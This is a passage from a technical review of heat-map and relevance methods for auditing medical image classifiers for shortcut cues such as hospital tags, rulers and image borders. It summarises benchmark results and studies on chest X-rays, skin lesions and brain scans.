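In the example, the first layer turns B into a mix of 0.4 A and 0.6 B, and the class token takes half its content from B in the second layer. Rollout therefore assigns 0.2 to the tag (A) and 0.3 to the blank patch (B). The remaining 0.5 stays with the class token if that token attended only to itself in the first layer. Rollout requires one run of the network and some matrix multiplication, and it produces a map with one value per patch.

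Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. In a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, they replaced words one at a time and measured the effect on the prediction. The rank correlation with these effects (1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation) was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger model that judged whether a text was positive or negative, they compared both with input gradients instead, and the last layer's correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

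Rollout gives the same map for every class because it tracks how attention mixes information but ignores how the network uses that information. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) introduced a class-specific version that combines the attention weights with gradients of the class score and removes negative values before combining the layers. Later, simpler variants multiply each attention weight by its gradient.

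### Attention-aware relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the class score and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides its share, called relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, and input i contributed aᵢwᵢⱼ (its value times the connecting weight), then

relevance passed from j to i = Rⱼ × aᵢwᵢⱼ / (sum of all contributions to j)

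A unit with relevance 6 whose inputs contributed 2 and 1 passes 4 back to the first input and 2 to the second. The total relevance stays the same at each layer back to the pixels, apart from small amounts that constant terms absorb.

Attention complicates this, because it multiplies attention weights by patch descriptions, and both depend on the image. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, divide the relevance of each product equally between the two. They also need a rule for softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores z into proportions s:

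relevance of raw score i = zᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × sum of all Rⱼ)

Here Rᵢ is the relevance that arrives at proportion i. The method takes about as much computation as one backward pass and produces a signed value for each pixel.

Achtibat and colleagues compared methods on a standard vision transformer by removing image patches in the order each map ranked them, first from most to least important and then in reverse. They measured the gap between the two curves of the network's confidence, where a larger gap means that the map ranked the patches better. AttnLRP scored 6.19, against 4.71 for a form of SHAP, 2.60 for rollout weighted by gradients, 1.54 for integrated gradients, 1.31 for plain rollout and 0.01 for random maps. Most of AttnLRP's lead seems to come from a noise-reducing rule for the ordinary layers. When they added that rule to an older form of relevance propagation, its score rose from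 2.53 to 6.06. The rule has a setting that needs tuning for each vision transformer.

Relevance maps depend partly on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that two networks with identical outputs for every input can get different maps. *Revisiting LRP* criticises existing versions of LRP for transformers because they ignore positional encoding, the numbers that mark each patch's position. This omission could matter for a tag that always appears in the same corner.

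The table compares the seven methods on an image 224 pixels wide.

| Method | Finest detail | Cost per image | Shows evidence against the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 1 pixel | 1 backward pass | No |
| Integrated gradients | 1 pixel | 20–300 backward passes | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | 16 or 32 pixels | Part of 1 backward pass | Only with reversed gradients |
| Occlusion | Size of the square | About 200 runs or more | Yes |
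| SHAP | Size of the regions | Often hundreds or thousands of runs | Yes |
| Attention rollout | 16 pixels | 1 run | No |
| AttnLRP | 1 pixel | About 1 backward pass | Yes |

### Randomising the weights

A map can look convincing without depending on what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output down to the input, and recomputing the map at each stage. A map that depends on the learned weights should change greatly. The maps from input gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Guided backpropagation, a variant of input gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map from a fully random network as from the trained one. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves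 no training.

The results for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the sizes of the values were still similar. But the pattern of positive and negative values lost all relation to the original almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. An auditor who displays only the size of each value could miss this change.

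*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test on chest X-rays with eight methods. It compared maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and 0 for unrelated ones. A method passed if its maps from the random and trained networks were less alike than its maps of two different X-rays. Five methods failed on a pneumothorax dataset and two on a pneumonia dataset. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation passed on both, although guided backpropagation had failed in the earlier study. Input gradients failed on the pneumothorax images despite having passed in that study.

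Differences in images, measures and pass marks may explain these contradictions. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also depends on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, both input gradients and guided backpropagation passed. A published result is therefore weak evidence about a different classifier, and auditors should run the test on their own classifier. The test requires no new training, and a few dozen images are enough for a first look.

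Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training images, then compared these networks' maps with those of normally trained networks. On images of handwritten digits, integrated gradients still outlined the digit for the networks trained on shuffled labels. This check requires retraining, which is usually quick on a small dataset.

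### Retraining and comparing methods

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order in which it sees the training images. Training again with another seed shows whether a map reflects something networks reliably learn from the data or an accident of one run. Arun and colleagues trained the same kind of network twice on the pneumothorax data and compared the maps. The similarity was 0.18 for SmoothGrad and 0.64 for the most repeatable method, XRAI, which uses integrated gradients to score whole regions. Two networks trained directly to outline the disease had a similarity of 0.98.

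A low figure does not prove the method is faulty. Two classifiers with the same accuracy may rely on different cues, especially after training on a few hundred images, and good maps of them should then differ. Auditors need both checks because a high figure can also be misleading. XRAI failed the weight-randomisation test on both datasets, so its maps may repeat well partly because they depend more on the image than on the network.

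Agreement between methods is more informative when the methods work in different ways. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad both use gradients and may share their errors, while occlusion uses only the model's scores. Even good methods may agree only loosely. Selvaraju and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.25 between Grad-CAM and occlusion over 2,510 photographs, which was higher than occlusion's correlation with any of the three established methods they compared. If only one of two maps highlights a ruler, the auditor can cover the ruler and see whether the score changes.

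### How well maps locate disease

Arun and colleagues compared maps from eight methods with outlines drawn by radiologists, scoring each method from 0 to 1 by how well it ranked diseased pixels above the rest. On the pneumothorax images, the methods scored between 0.02 and 0.22, while a network trained on outlines scored 0.40. They also averaged all the outlines in the training and validation data into a single map, which they used for every patient. This average map scored 0.14, and only XRAI did significantly better. For pneumonia, the methods scored 0.16 to 0.52, the average map 0.47, and a network trained on marked boxes 0.60. Most methods therefore located the disease no better than a map of where it usually occurs.

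*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 24% lower than the radiologists'. The gap was largest for small findings and those with complicated shapes, and reached 76% for lung lesions.

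One of the ten findings was medical devices, including chest drains, which matter here because a classifier can use them as shortcuts. The classifier detected devices with an AUC of 0.97, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on a device only about 36% of the time. The classifier may have partly inferred the devices from other signs that a patient was very sick. Even so, if a map doesn't highlight a drain, that is only weak evidence that the classifier ignored it.

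These scores penalize a map for missing the disease, whether the mapping method is poor or the classifier relied on something else and the map correctly shows it. An auditor looking for shortcuts is trying to find the second case.

Both studies used convolutional networks. Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, studied a vision transformer and compared Grad-CAM with rollout weighted by gradients. They removed the patches each map ranked as most important first and measured the model's average remaining confidence, so lower is better. On one of their three test sets, average confidence was 0.04 for the rollout maps and 0.12 for Grad-CAM, and the other two sets gave similar results. More of the heat in the rollout maps also fell on the disease, although the share was still small (0.16 against 0.11 on the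 same set). Three radiologists rated 47% of the rollout maps and 39% of the Grad-CAM maps as useful.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, using 1,000 everyday photographs. One common test checks whether the heat map's brightest point falls inside a box around the object. Grad-CAM scored 98% on this test with a standard convolutional network and 100% with three of the newer networks. But the objects were large and central, and a random point scored 61%. The researchers also measured how much of the heat lay within the object's exact outline. No method they tested exceeded 60% on any network, compared with 18% for heat spread evenly over the image.

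The methods' ranking also varied between networks, with an average rank correlation of only 0.35. Grad-CAM placed 58% of its heat on the object in the standard convolutional network but 27% in a transformer with linear attention. A stable map can also be a poor guide to location. Plain rollout's maps barely changed when the researchers altered the image slightly, but their brightest point fell inside the box 64% of the time, hardly better than chance.

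### Choosing a method

For a suspected small tag or ruler, occlusion is the best starting point. The square should be slightly larger than the cue, because a smaller one could leave enough visible for the classifier to recognise. Filling the square with nearby background makes the altered image look less strange than filling it with plain grey. If the image contains several suspect cues, SHAP with a separate region for each can show whether the classifier can use one when another is hidden. Integrated gradients can add fine detail if the baseline differs in brightness from the cue. Grad-CAM is useful for a quick look through the whole dataset, but its grid is too coarse to rule out that the classifier relies on a small cue.

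None of these methods suits a diffuse texture, such as scanner noise. Covering one patch leaves the same noise in all the others, so the score may hardly change whichever patch is covered. Pixel-level maps show where the score is sensitive, but not whether it responds to the tissue or to the noise on top of it. Heat where there is no tissue is a warning, as in the photoacoustic study described earlier. A more direct test is to change the texture across the whole image and measure how the score responds.

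For a standard vision transformer with a class token, AttnLRP or gradient-weighted rollout is a better choice than raw attention or plain rollout, which do not depend on the class. Many newer transformers restrict attention to small windows or progressively merge patches. Nishankar and colleagues note that plain rollout does not apply to these designs and that the published AttnLRP software has no rules for their forms of attention. *HiLRP* (2026) tested 14 methods on ten networks and found no earlier method that was reliable across transformer families. It offers relevance rules for a wider range of designs. Occlusion works on all these designs, so the auditor can compare any newer method with it.

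## What heat maps have revealed and missed

### Thirty melanoma classifiers

Heat maps have pointed to shortcuts in classifiers that scored well on held-out images. Young, Booth and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, trained 30 networks to tell melanomas from moles, using the public HAM10000 collection. Setting aside 200 images of each class for testing left only 414 melanoma images, which they expanded to 1,656 by adding altered copies. They then tried different training settings on 15 random subsets with 818 images per class.

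The models' mean AUC was 85%, with little variation between them, and on average they detected 87% of the melanomas. Young and colleagues cite an AUC of about 79% for dermatologists, although on different test images. At least 25 of the 30 models misclassified each of 17 test images, but these images may simply have been hard to classify, since three primary care doctors got only four, five and six of them right.

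The researchers used Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, to make heat maps for a random selection of the models. In one example, two models had an AUC of 85%, but one classified a melanoma correctly with a confidence of 0.999 and the other classified it as a mole with a confidence of 0.996. The maps for the model that misclassified it highlighted the dark corners of the image.

Models with the same AUC can have very different heat maps. Across three models with identical AUCs, the structural similarity of the maps varied by 20% on average. Starting to randomise the weights of a single model reduced the similarity by about as much (23% for Grad-CAM and 17% for SHAP).

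The evidence about the corners comes from a few striking maps. Young and colleagues did not cover or brighten the corners to see whether the diagnosis changed. Most of the other maps were too coarse to interpret, and in one example the Grad-CAM overlay hid almost the whole lesion. The researchers advise against trusting a prediction just because its map is centred on the lesion, but suggest that a map centred on something clearly irrelevant could be a reason to ignore the prediction.

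### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

A heat map that suggests a shortcut is more convincing if someone then edits the image and checks whether the classifier's score changes. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, did this for classifiers that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They modeled their classifiers on several published systems, whose developers had taken all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another.

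The small COVID-19 dataset had 408 X-rays from 262 patients, gathered from scientific papers and websites. The other class had more than 112,000 X-rays from a single American hospital. Anything that differed between the sources, such as lettering or cropping, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. In an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" and says that techniques for reducing milder confounding do not work when the match is perfect.

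The classifiers did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Performance also fell when the researchers trained on the Spanish images and tested on the original ones, although both classes of Spanish images came from the same region. Simpler models had the same problem. The drop persisted when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differing label definitions do not explain it. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the researchers audited hundreds of models.

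DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of using a single black one. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows, image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. On one COVID-19 X-ray, the brightest areas were the bottom corners of the image.

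The researchers tested the letters' effect by swapping them between a COVID-19 X-ray and one without COVID-19. The classifier's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first image and rose by a factor of about a million for the second. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the COVID-19 image's score as much, and only four raised the other image's score more.

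The maps also suggested a less obvious cue, the position of the shoulders. They highlighted the shoulders in COVID-19 images, where they tended to be at the top edge, but not in the other images, where they were slightly lower. When the researchers moved the shoulders in an image without COVID-19 to the top corners, the classifier's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about 700. Again, only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the classifier responded to the cues but not how often the cues determined its diagnosis.

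Some of the performance that remained on external data may also have come from shortcuts. Networks recognised the patient's sex and the X-ray view well at new hospitals, and some differences in positioning between patients with and without COVID-19 appeared in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of the performance.

### Planting a cue

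These studies found shortcuts, but they cannot show how many the maps missed, because nobody knows everything the classifiers relied on. Researchers can measure this by adding a known cue to the training images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did so in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They had networks sort 12,282 hand X-rays into five stages of growth and 5,778 knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and they also used photographs of dogs. In each experiment they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag could mark children who had not reached puberty.

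To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images without the cue that the network had assigned to other classes, and added the cue:

spurious score = images that switch to the cue's class / all images tested

If the tag moves 90 of 100 hand X-rays to the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model "spurious" (faulty) if its score was above 0.85, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class. They did not study models with scores in between, such as one that follows the tag on half of the images, although many real shortcuts may be like this.

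They then compared heat maps using structural similarity. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. They defined three measures and a variant of the last one:

| Measure | Maps compared | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Faulty model on images with the cue, against an ideal map that highlights only the cue | The method finds the cue |
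| Cause for concern | Faulty and normal models, both on images without the cue | The maps give no warning |
| False alarm | Normal and faulty models, both on images with the cue | The normal model looks faulty |
| False alarm against the ideal | Normal model on images with the cue, against the ideal map | The normal model seems to use the cue |

The results for the hand X-rays were:

| Cue and measure | Input gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
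|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods found the tag fairly well when the faulty model relied on it. The known-cue values for the knee X-rays were lower, at 0.47 to 0.51 for three methods and 0.76 for guided backpropagation. Results for the stripes were similar to those for the tag.

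The methods mostly failed to find the blur, even though the researchers knew where it was. But the paper's appendix lists much higher values, from 0.49 to 0.92, for what appears to be the same comparison on the hand X-rays, so the result for blur is less certain than the result for the tag.

### False alarms

The maps also highlighted the tag in models that hardly used it. On the hand X-rays, the input gradient maps had a similarity to the ideal map of 0.65 for the faulty model and 0.56 for the normal one. On the knee X-rays, the gap for SmoothGrad was only 0.01. On the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient maps were slightly closer to the ideal than the faulty model's (0.76 against 0.71). A tag has sharp edges and high contrast, so it may produce large gradients even in a network whose later layers discard it.

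Structural similarity may exaggerate the problem, because two maps can score well by being dark in the same places. The researchers describe the hand maps as quite faint, so part of their match with the ideal map may come from the empty background. Even so, a bright tag on a gradient map does not prove that the classifier relies on the tag.

### Whether maps warn of an unknown cue

The cause-for-concern measure represents an auditor who does not know about the tag and examines only images without one. The researchers define a low value as favourable because it means the faulty model's maps look different from the normal model's. Guided backpropagation had high or moderate values, 0.75 on hands and 0.66 on knees, so its maps for the two models looked much alike. The other three methods scored 0.32 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale.

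Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown cue. One of their arguments is that maps are more likely to raise a false alarm than to reveal a defect, since the false-alarm values are usually higher than the cause-for-concern values. This does not follow, because lower cause-for-concern values mean that the two models' maps differ more.

Their conclusion is still reasonable for other reasons. An auditor usually has no normal copy of the classifier for comparison and would have to notice something wrong from its maps alone. If an image contains no tag, its map cannot highlight one, so even a map that looked unusual would not show the auditor what to look for.

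Arun and colleagues trained the same kind of network twice and found that maps from two normal models can also differ a great deal. None of Adebayo and colleagues' measures compares two normal models, so a value of 0.35 could reflect the shortcut, ordinary variation between training runs, or both.

### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge models that identified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues, but not the others. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

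SmoothGrad provided the heat maps. Another method, TCAV, tests concepts that the user chooses. The user collects images that contain a concept, such as a tag, and TCAV measures how strongly the score for a class responds when the network's internal description of an image moves towards that concept. The remaining method listed the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The median ratings were:

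| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps gave it a median rating of 3, compared with 4 among those who saw only predictions, a difference the researchers report as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital could not rely on that rating to keep a faulty model out of use.

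TCAV cannot discover a cue that nobody has thought of, because the user has to supply examples of it. It also detected the blur poorly when the researchers tested for it directly. The study used dog photographs, and most participants had no specialist knowledge of them, so radiologists examining X-rays might do better or worse.

### Changing the strength of the link

Some methods did better in a different experiment. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, trained classifiers to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on X-rays from CheXpert. They added a cue (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction) to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the images with cardiomegaly and to none of the others, so every patient with the cue had the disease. The test images contained the same share of cues, so the AUC rose as the researchers added more, and was almost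 1 when every diseased image had one. On an ordinary held-out test, the classifier that relied most on the cue would therefore have looked like the best one.

Sun and colleagues scored the heat maps in two ways. Confounder sensitivity is the share of the cue's pixels that fall within the most important tenth of the map:

confounder sensitivity = cue pixels in the top 10% of the map / all cue pixels

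The first score should be near zero if the model ignores the cue and should rise as the model relies on the cue more. The other score, normalised cross-correlation, compares the maps of the same image with and without the cue. It should be high for a model trained without cues and fall when the model relies on one. To be sure that the cue had affected the prediction, the researchers calculated both scores only on images in which it changed the predicted class, using at most 100 images per test.

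SHAP and Attri-Net, a classifier with a built-in heat map, came closest to this behaviour. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did worse. Guided backpropagation had similar confounder sensitivity whether or not the training data contained cues, so its maps could not be used to tell a model with a shortcut from one without. In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, guided backpropagation similarly scored highest both for finding the tag and for false alarms.

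SHAP probably did well because it directly measures changes in the score. It was excellent at finding the tag but poor at finding the vertical lines. Sun and colleagues explain that a tag is small enough to fit inside one of SHAP's regions, while a long line crosses many regions that each also contain a lot of ordinary tissue.

Grad-CAM's coarse grid may have put it at a disadvantage. On a 7-by-7 grid, the top tenth of the image is only about five cells, so high values over the heart can fill all of them and exclude a small tag in the corner. The score does not measure whether a person looking at such a map would still have noticed the tag.

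### A classifier that computes its own map

Attri-Net differs from the other methods because it makes its prediction from the map. For each disease, a generator network produces a map of the changes that would make the image look as if it belonged to the opposite class. The classifier divides this map into blocks, averages the values in each block, and uses a weighted sum of the averages to predict the disease. *Attri-Net* (2024), a later paper from the same group, uses blocks of 32 by 32 pixels on images 320 pixels wide, which gives 100 averages:

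probability of disease = σ(w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₁₀₀m₁₀₀)

Here m is the average value in a block, w is its weight, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying the map by the weights shows exactly how much each block contributed to the prediction. Other heat maps only estimate these contributions for networks that make predictions differently.

The guarantee covers only this final step. The generator is a deep network that processes the whole image, so it could in principle respond to a tag by changing the map over the heart. The map would then correctly show which blocks determined the prediction, but not which part of the original image caused it.

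During training, Attri-Net also learns an average map for each class. The researchers tested this on CheXpert images after adding the tag "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the cardiomegaly cases. The top 10% of pixels in the average cardiomegaly map included 74.7% of the tag's pixels, and the text was legible. Faint traces of the tag also appeared in the average map for oedema (fluid in the lungs), although the researchers had not linked the two directly. They suggest this happened because cardiomegaly and oedema often occur together in the data. An auditor who checked only the cardiomegaly map would have missed these traces.

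When the researchers trained the model to keep its map within the centre of the image, the share of tag pixels in the top tenth fell to 0.2%. They interpret this as less reliance on the tag, but their evidence is the map itself, and the training directly penalised maps that highlighted the corner. Comparing the model's diagnoses on images with and without the tag would be a better check.

Attri-Net's AUC on CheXpert was 0.873, close to a standard network's 0.875. But without extra guidance, it did not locate disease better than SHAP. On the same dataset, 20.7% of its highlighting fell inside the outlines of the disease, compared with 21.9% for SHAP.

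A developer also cannot use Attri-Net to inspect an existing classifier. They would have to train an Attri-Net model instead, and it might learn different shortcuts. Sun and colleagues noticed that SHAP tended to highlight only the planted cue in the standard network, while Attri-Net also highlighted signs of an enlarged heart. This may reflect a real difference between the two models. The researchers expect Attri-Net to work best where anatomy has a fairly fixed position, as in chest X-rays. This could make it harder to use on skin images.

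### Why the trials reach different conclusions

Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty behaviour, while Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps are ineffective for detecting unknown cues. They disagree partly because they tested different methods. The only method tested in both studies was guided backpropagation, which did badly each time.

The studies also tested different things. Sun and colleagues used images in which they knew which pixels belonged to the cue, and calculated whether the map highlighted them. This is close to the known-cue test of Adebayo and colleagues, in which most methods also did fairly well when the cue was a tag. Sun and colleagues did not ask people to find an unknown cue, and they name experiments with people as future work.

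Heat maps are therefore most useful for checking a visible cue that the auditor already suspects. Adebayo and colleagues recommend choosing images that contain the cue and computing the map for the class linked to it. Maps of other images, or for another class, may show nothing unusual. If there are enough data without the cue, comparing the results with those from a model trained on such data would help identify false alarms.

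Maps can also suggest cues that nobody expected, such as the shoulders in the COVID-19 images. But the auditor has to examine images in which the cue is visible and recognise it as suspicious. If a cue appears in 5% of images, a random sample of 20 will contain no examples about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). With 60 images, the figure falls to about 5%. In the Allen School article, Janizek says of COVID-19 classifiers that "Problems only become clear once you look at many images."

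Heat maps are easier to review for small datasets, because one person can look at a few hundred of them. Young and colleagues point out that manual review becomes impractical with large test sets. *RoentMod* (2025), which introduces a tool for editing chest X-rays, also criticises heat maps because experts have to review large numbers of them by hand.

### Cues that people cannot recognise

Looking at more heat maps will not help an auditor who cannot recognise the shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Puyol-Antón and Hammers, 2025) notes that most heat-map analyses examine one image at a time and assume that people can see the shortcut.

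In *Mask of Truth*, SHAP showed that a model detecting cardiomegaly on X-rays from the Spanish collection PadChest used pacemakers as evidence, as well as the heart itself. A radiologist can understand this link because people with heart disease are more likely to have a pacemaker. But when the researchers hid the heart, SHAP highlighted areas near the edge of the image that had no apparent connection to the diagnosis. The map showed where the model found information but not what the information was. The researchers also warn that SHAP may miss diffuse cues.

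Heat maps can fail even on tasks where the relevant region is known. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) tested several methods on such tasks using brain scans, including one based on the thickness of the insula, a fold of the brain's surface. Grad-CAM failed to locate some of the known regions, and layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted irrelevant ones. Different methods also produced mutually exclusive maps for the same model and data. The paper attributes the failures to differences between brain scans and the everyday photographs the methods were designed for. An auditor may therefore need to retest a method before using it on another kind of scan, even if it did well on photographs or chest X-rays.

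### Attention to text in the corner

Work on vision transformers shows why attention to a cue is weak evidence of a shortcut. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, each of which calculates its own attention weights. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined all 144 heads in a standard model, using 200 X-rays from the public COVID-19 collection that DeGrave and colleagues used. In 62% of the images, one head gave the top-left corner more than twice as much attention as the centre. The figure was 79% for 200 images from an American collection.

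The attention head responded to text or other markings. When the researchers replaced the corner with realistic background, attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 COVID-19 images. Attention to the lungs rose by 52% on average in images where the head had focused on the corner, and hardly changed in the others. An auditor looking at this head's attention map could easily conclude that the model was basing its diagnosis on hospital labels.

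The researchers then disabled the same head in a transformer trained to diagnose chest X-rays. This changed 4.9% of the predictions for images where the head had favoured the corner and 5.2% for the other images. When they disabled two more heads with unusually concentrated attention, the figures were 9.8% and 11.7%. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. Disabling the original head in a classifier trained on another dataset gave a similar result.

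Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that other parts of the network carry the same information about the text, so removing a few heads does not remove the shortcut. This is possible, but the classifier may instead make little use of the text. The researchers first found the head that attends to text in a model trained only on everyday photographs, so it could not yet have learned that text predicts a disease. Its behaviour barely changed after further training on 200 X-rays, perhaps because the text was useful for the diagnosis or because the training did not penalise attention to the text. The edited images could help settle the question if the researchers measured how erasing the text changed the diagnosis as well as the attention.

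## Testing for a shortcut across the whole dataset

An auditor who looks through heat maps one at a time can find support for almost any suspicion. Suppose a classifier ignores hospital tags, but its maps are noisy, and in 5% of images the brightest point falls near the tag by chance. In a set of 300 images, that would produce about 15 maps that an auditor could present as evidence of a shortcut. A developer who trusts the classifier could respond with maps centred on the lungs. All of these maps would be real, but neither selection would show how often the classifier relies on the tag.

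Pooling the saliency maps avoids this problem because it uses every image. The simplest way is to average them, but averaging dilutes rare cues. If a tag appears in 10% of images, its corner of the average map gets only a tenth of the saliency it has in those images. The tag also has to be in the same place each time to stand out in the average.

### Clustering heat maps

Sorting the maps into groups can keep a rare cue separate. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) for this purpose. The auditor computes a map for every image of a class using layer-wise relevance propagation, then shrinks all the maps to the same small size. A clustering program measures how similar each pair of maps is and stores the results in a matrix W. From this it calculates

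L = D − W

where D is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of W. If the maps form k groups with no similarity between groups, L has exactly k eigenvalues equal to zero. (Eigenvalues are numbers that summarise a matrix's structure.) Real groups overlap a little, so the auditor looks for a jump. Eigenvalues of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.31 would suggest four groups. The auditor then looks at a few maps from each group instead of all of them.

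Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this method to an older type of image classifier that recognised horses in a public photograph collection. They found four groups of maps. One centred on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two centred on a photographer's source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. The researchers also used the method on a neural network trained on the same collection and found a shortcut they had missed when inspecting maps by hand. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the pictures square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures.

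Clustering has also been useful on brain scans. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) used 1,980 scans from 360 people, with half of the scans from patients with Alzheimer's disease. The researchers trained networks on whole heads, on brains that software had cut out of the skull, and on versions of both reduced to pure black and white. In one of the black-and-white whole-head models, a group of maps highlighted the skull, which the researchers call an unexpected strategy for diagnosing Alzheimer's.

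The maps for the brain-only images were brightest along the brain's edge. Using only the brain instead of the whole head raised accuracy from 71% to 82%, and removing nearly all the texture hardly reduced it. On scans from the researchers' own hospital, the brain-only model's accuracy fell to 73%, barely above the whole-head model's 72%. Alzheimer's shrinks the brain, so its outline is not purely a shortcut, but the outline also depends on the software that draws it.

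A smaller study by the same group shows that models with similar accuracy can produce different clusters. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*, used 226 scans of patients and 226 of healthy people. A model trained on brain-only images was 77% accurate, and one trained to concentrate its relevance inside the brain was 76% accurate. Only the second model's maps formed groups that roughly matched patients and healthy people, and only after the researchers warped all the maps to a standard brain shape. Warping also merged groups of the first model's maps that had differed in position. Because warping can hide a cue that depends on where the head lies in the image, an auditor should cluster the maps before and after warping.

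Clustering has several weaknesses. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extended SpRAy to larger datasets, calls the choice of the number of clusters critical. The method also groups maps by where the heat appears, so a tag that moves between corners can end up in several small clusters. Small clusters are hard to recognise in a small dataset. A cue that appears in 5% of 200 images produces only ten maps. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy with scarce data and found that it struggled with complex features and very rare groups.

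### Pooling by named segment

A cue that moves around is easier to track by name than by position. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, outline named parts of each image, such as "eyes" or "watermark", and calculate

segment score = total heat inside the segment / number of pixels in the segment

The auditor ranks the segments within each image, then averages the scores or ranks for each segment name across the dataset. A ruler therefore gets one row in the resulting table, wherever it appears in the images. The auditor can average only over images that contain the segment, which keeps rare cues visible, or over all images, counting the segment as zero where it is absent.

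Hinns and Martens tested this on photographs of horses and zebras. They put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra training pictures and trained a separate network for each percentage of marked pictures. The watermark clearly stood out in the tables once about 15% of the zebra pictures had one. Even at 25%, accuracy on test pictures with and without watermarks differed by only 3.6 percentage points. But they never put the watermark on pictures of horses, and a test with marked horses might have exposed the shortcut at a lower percentage.

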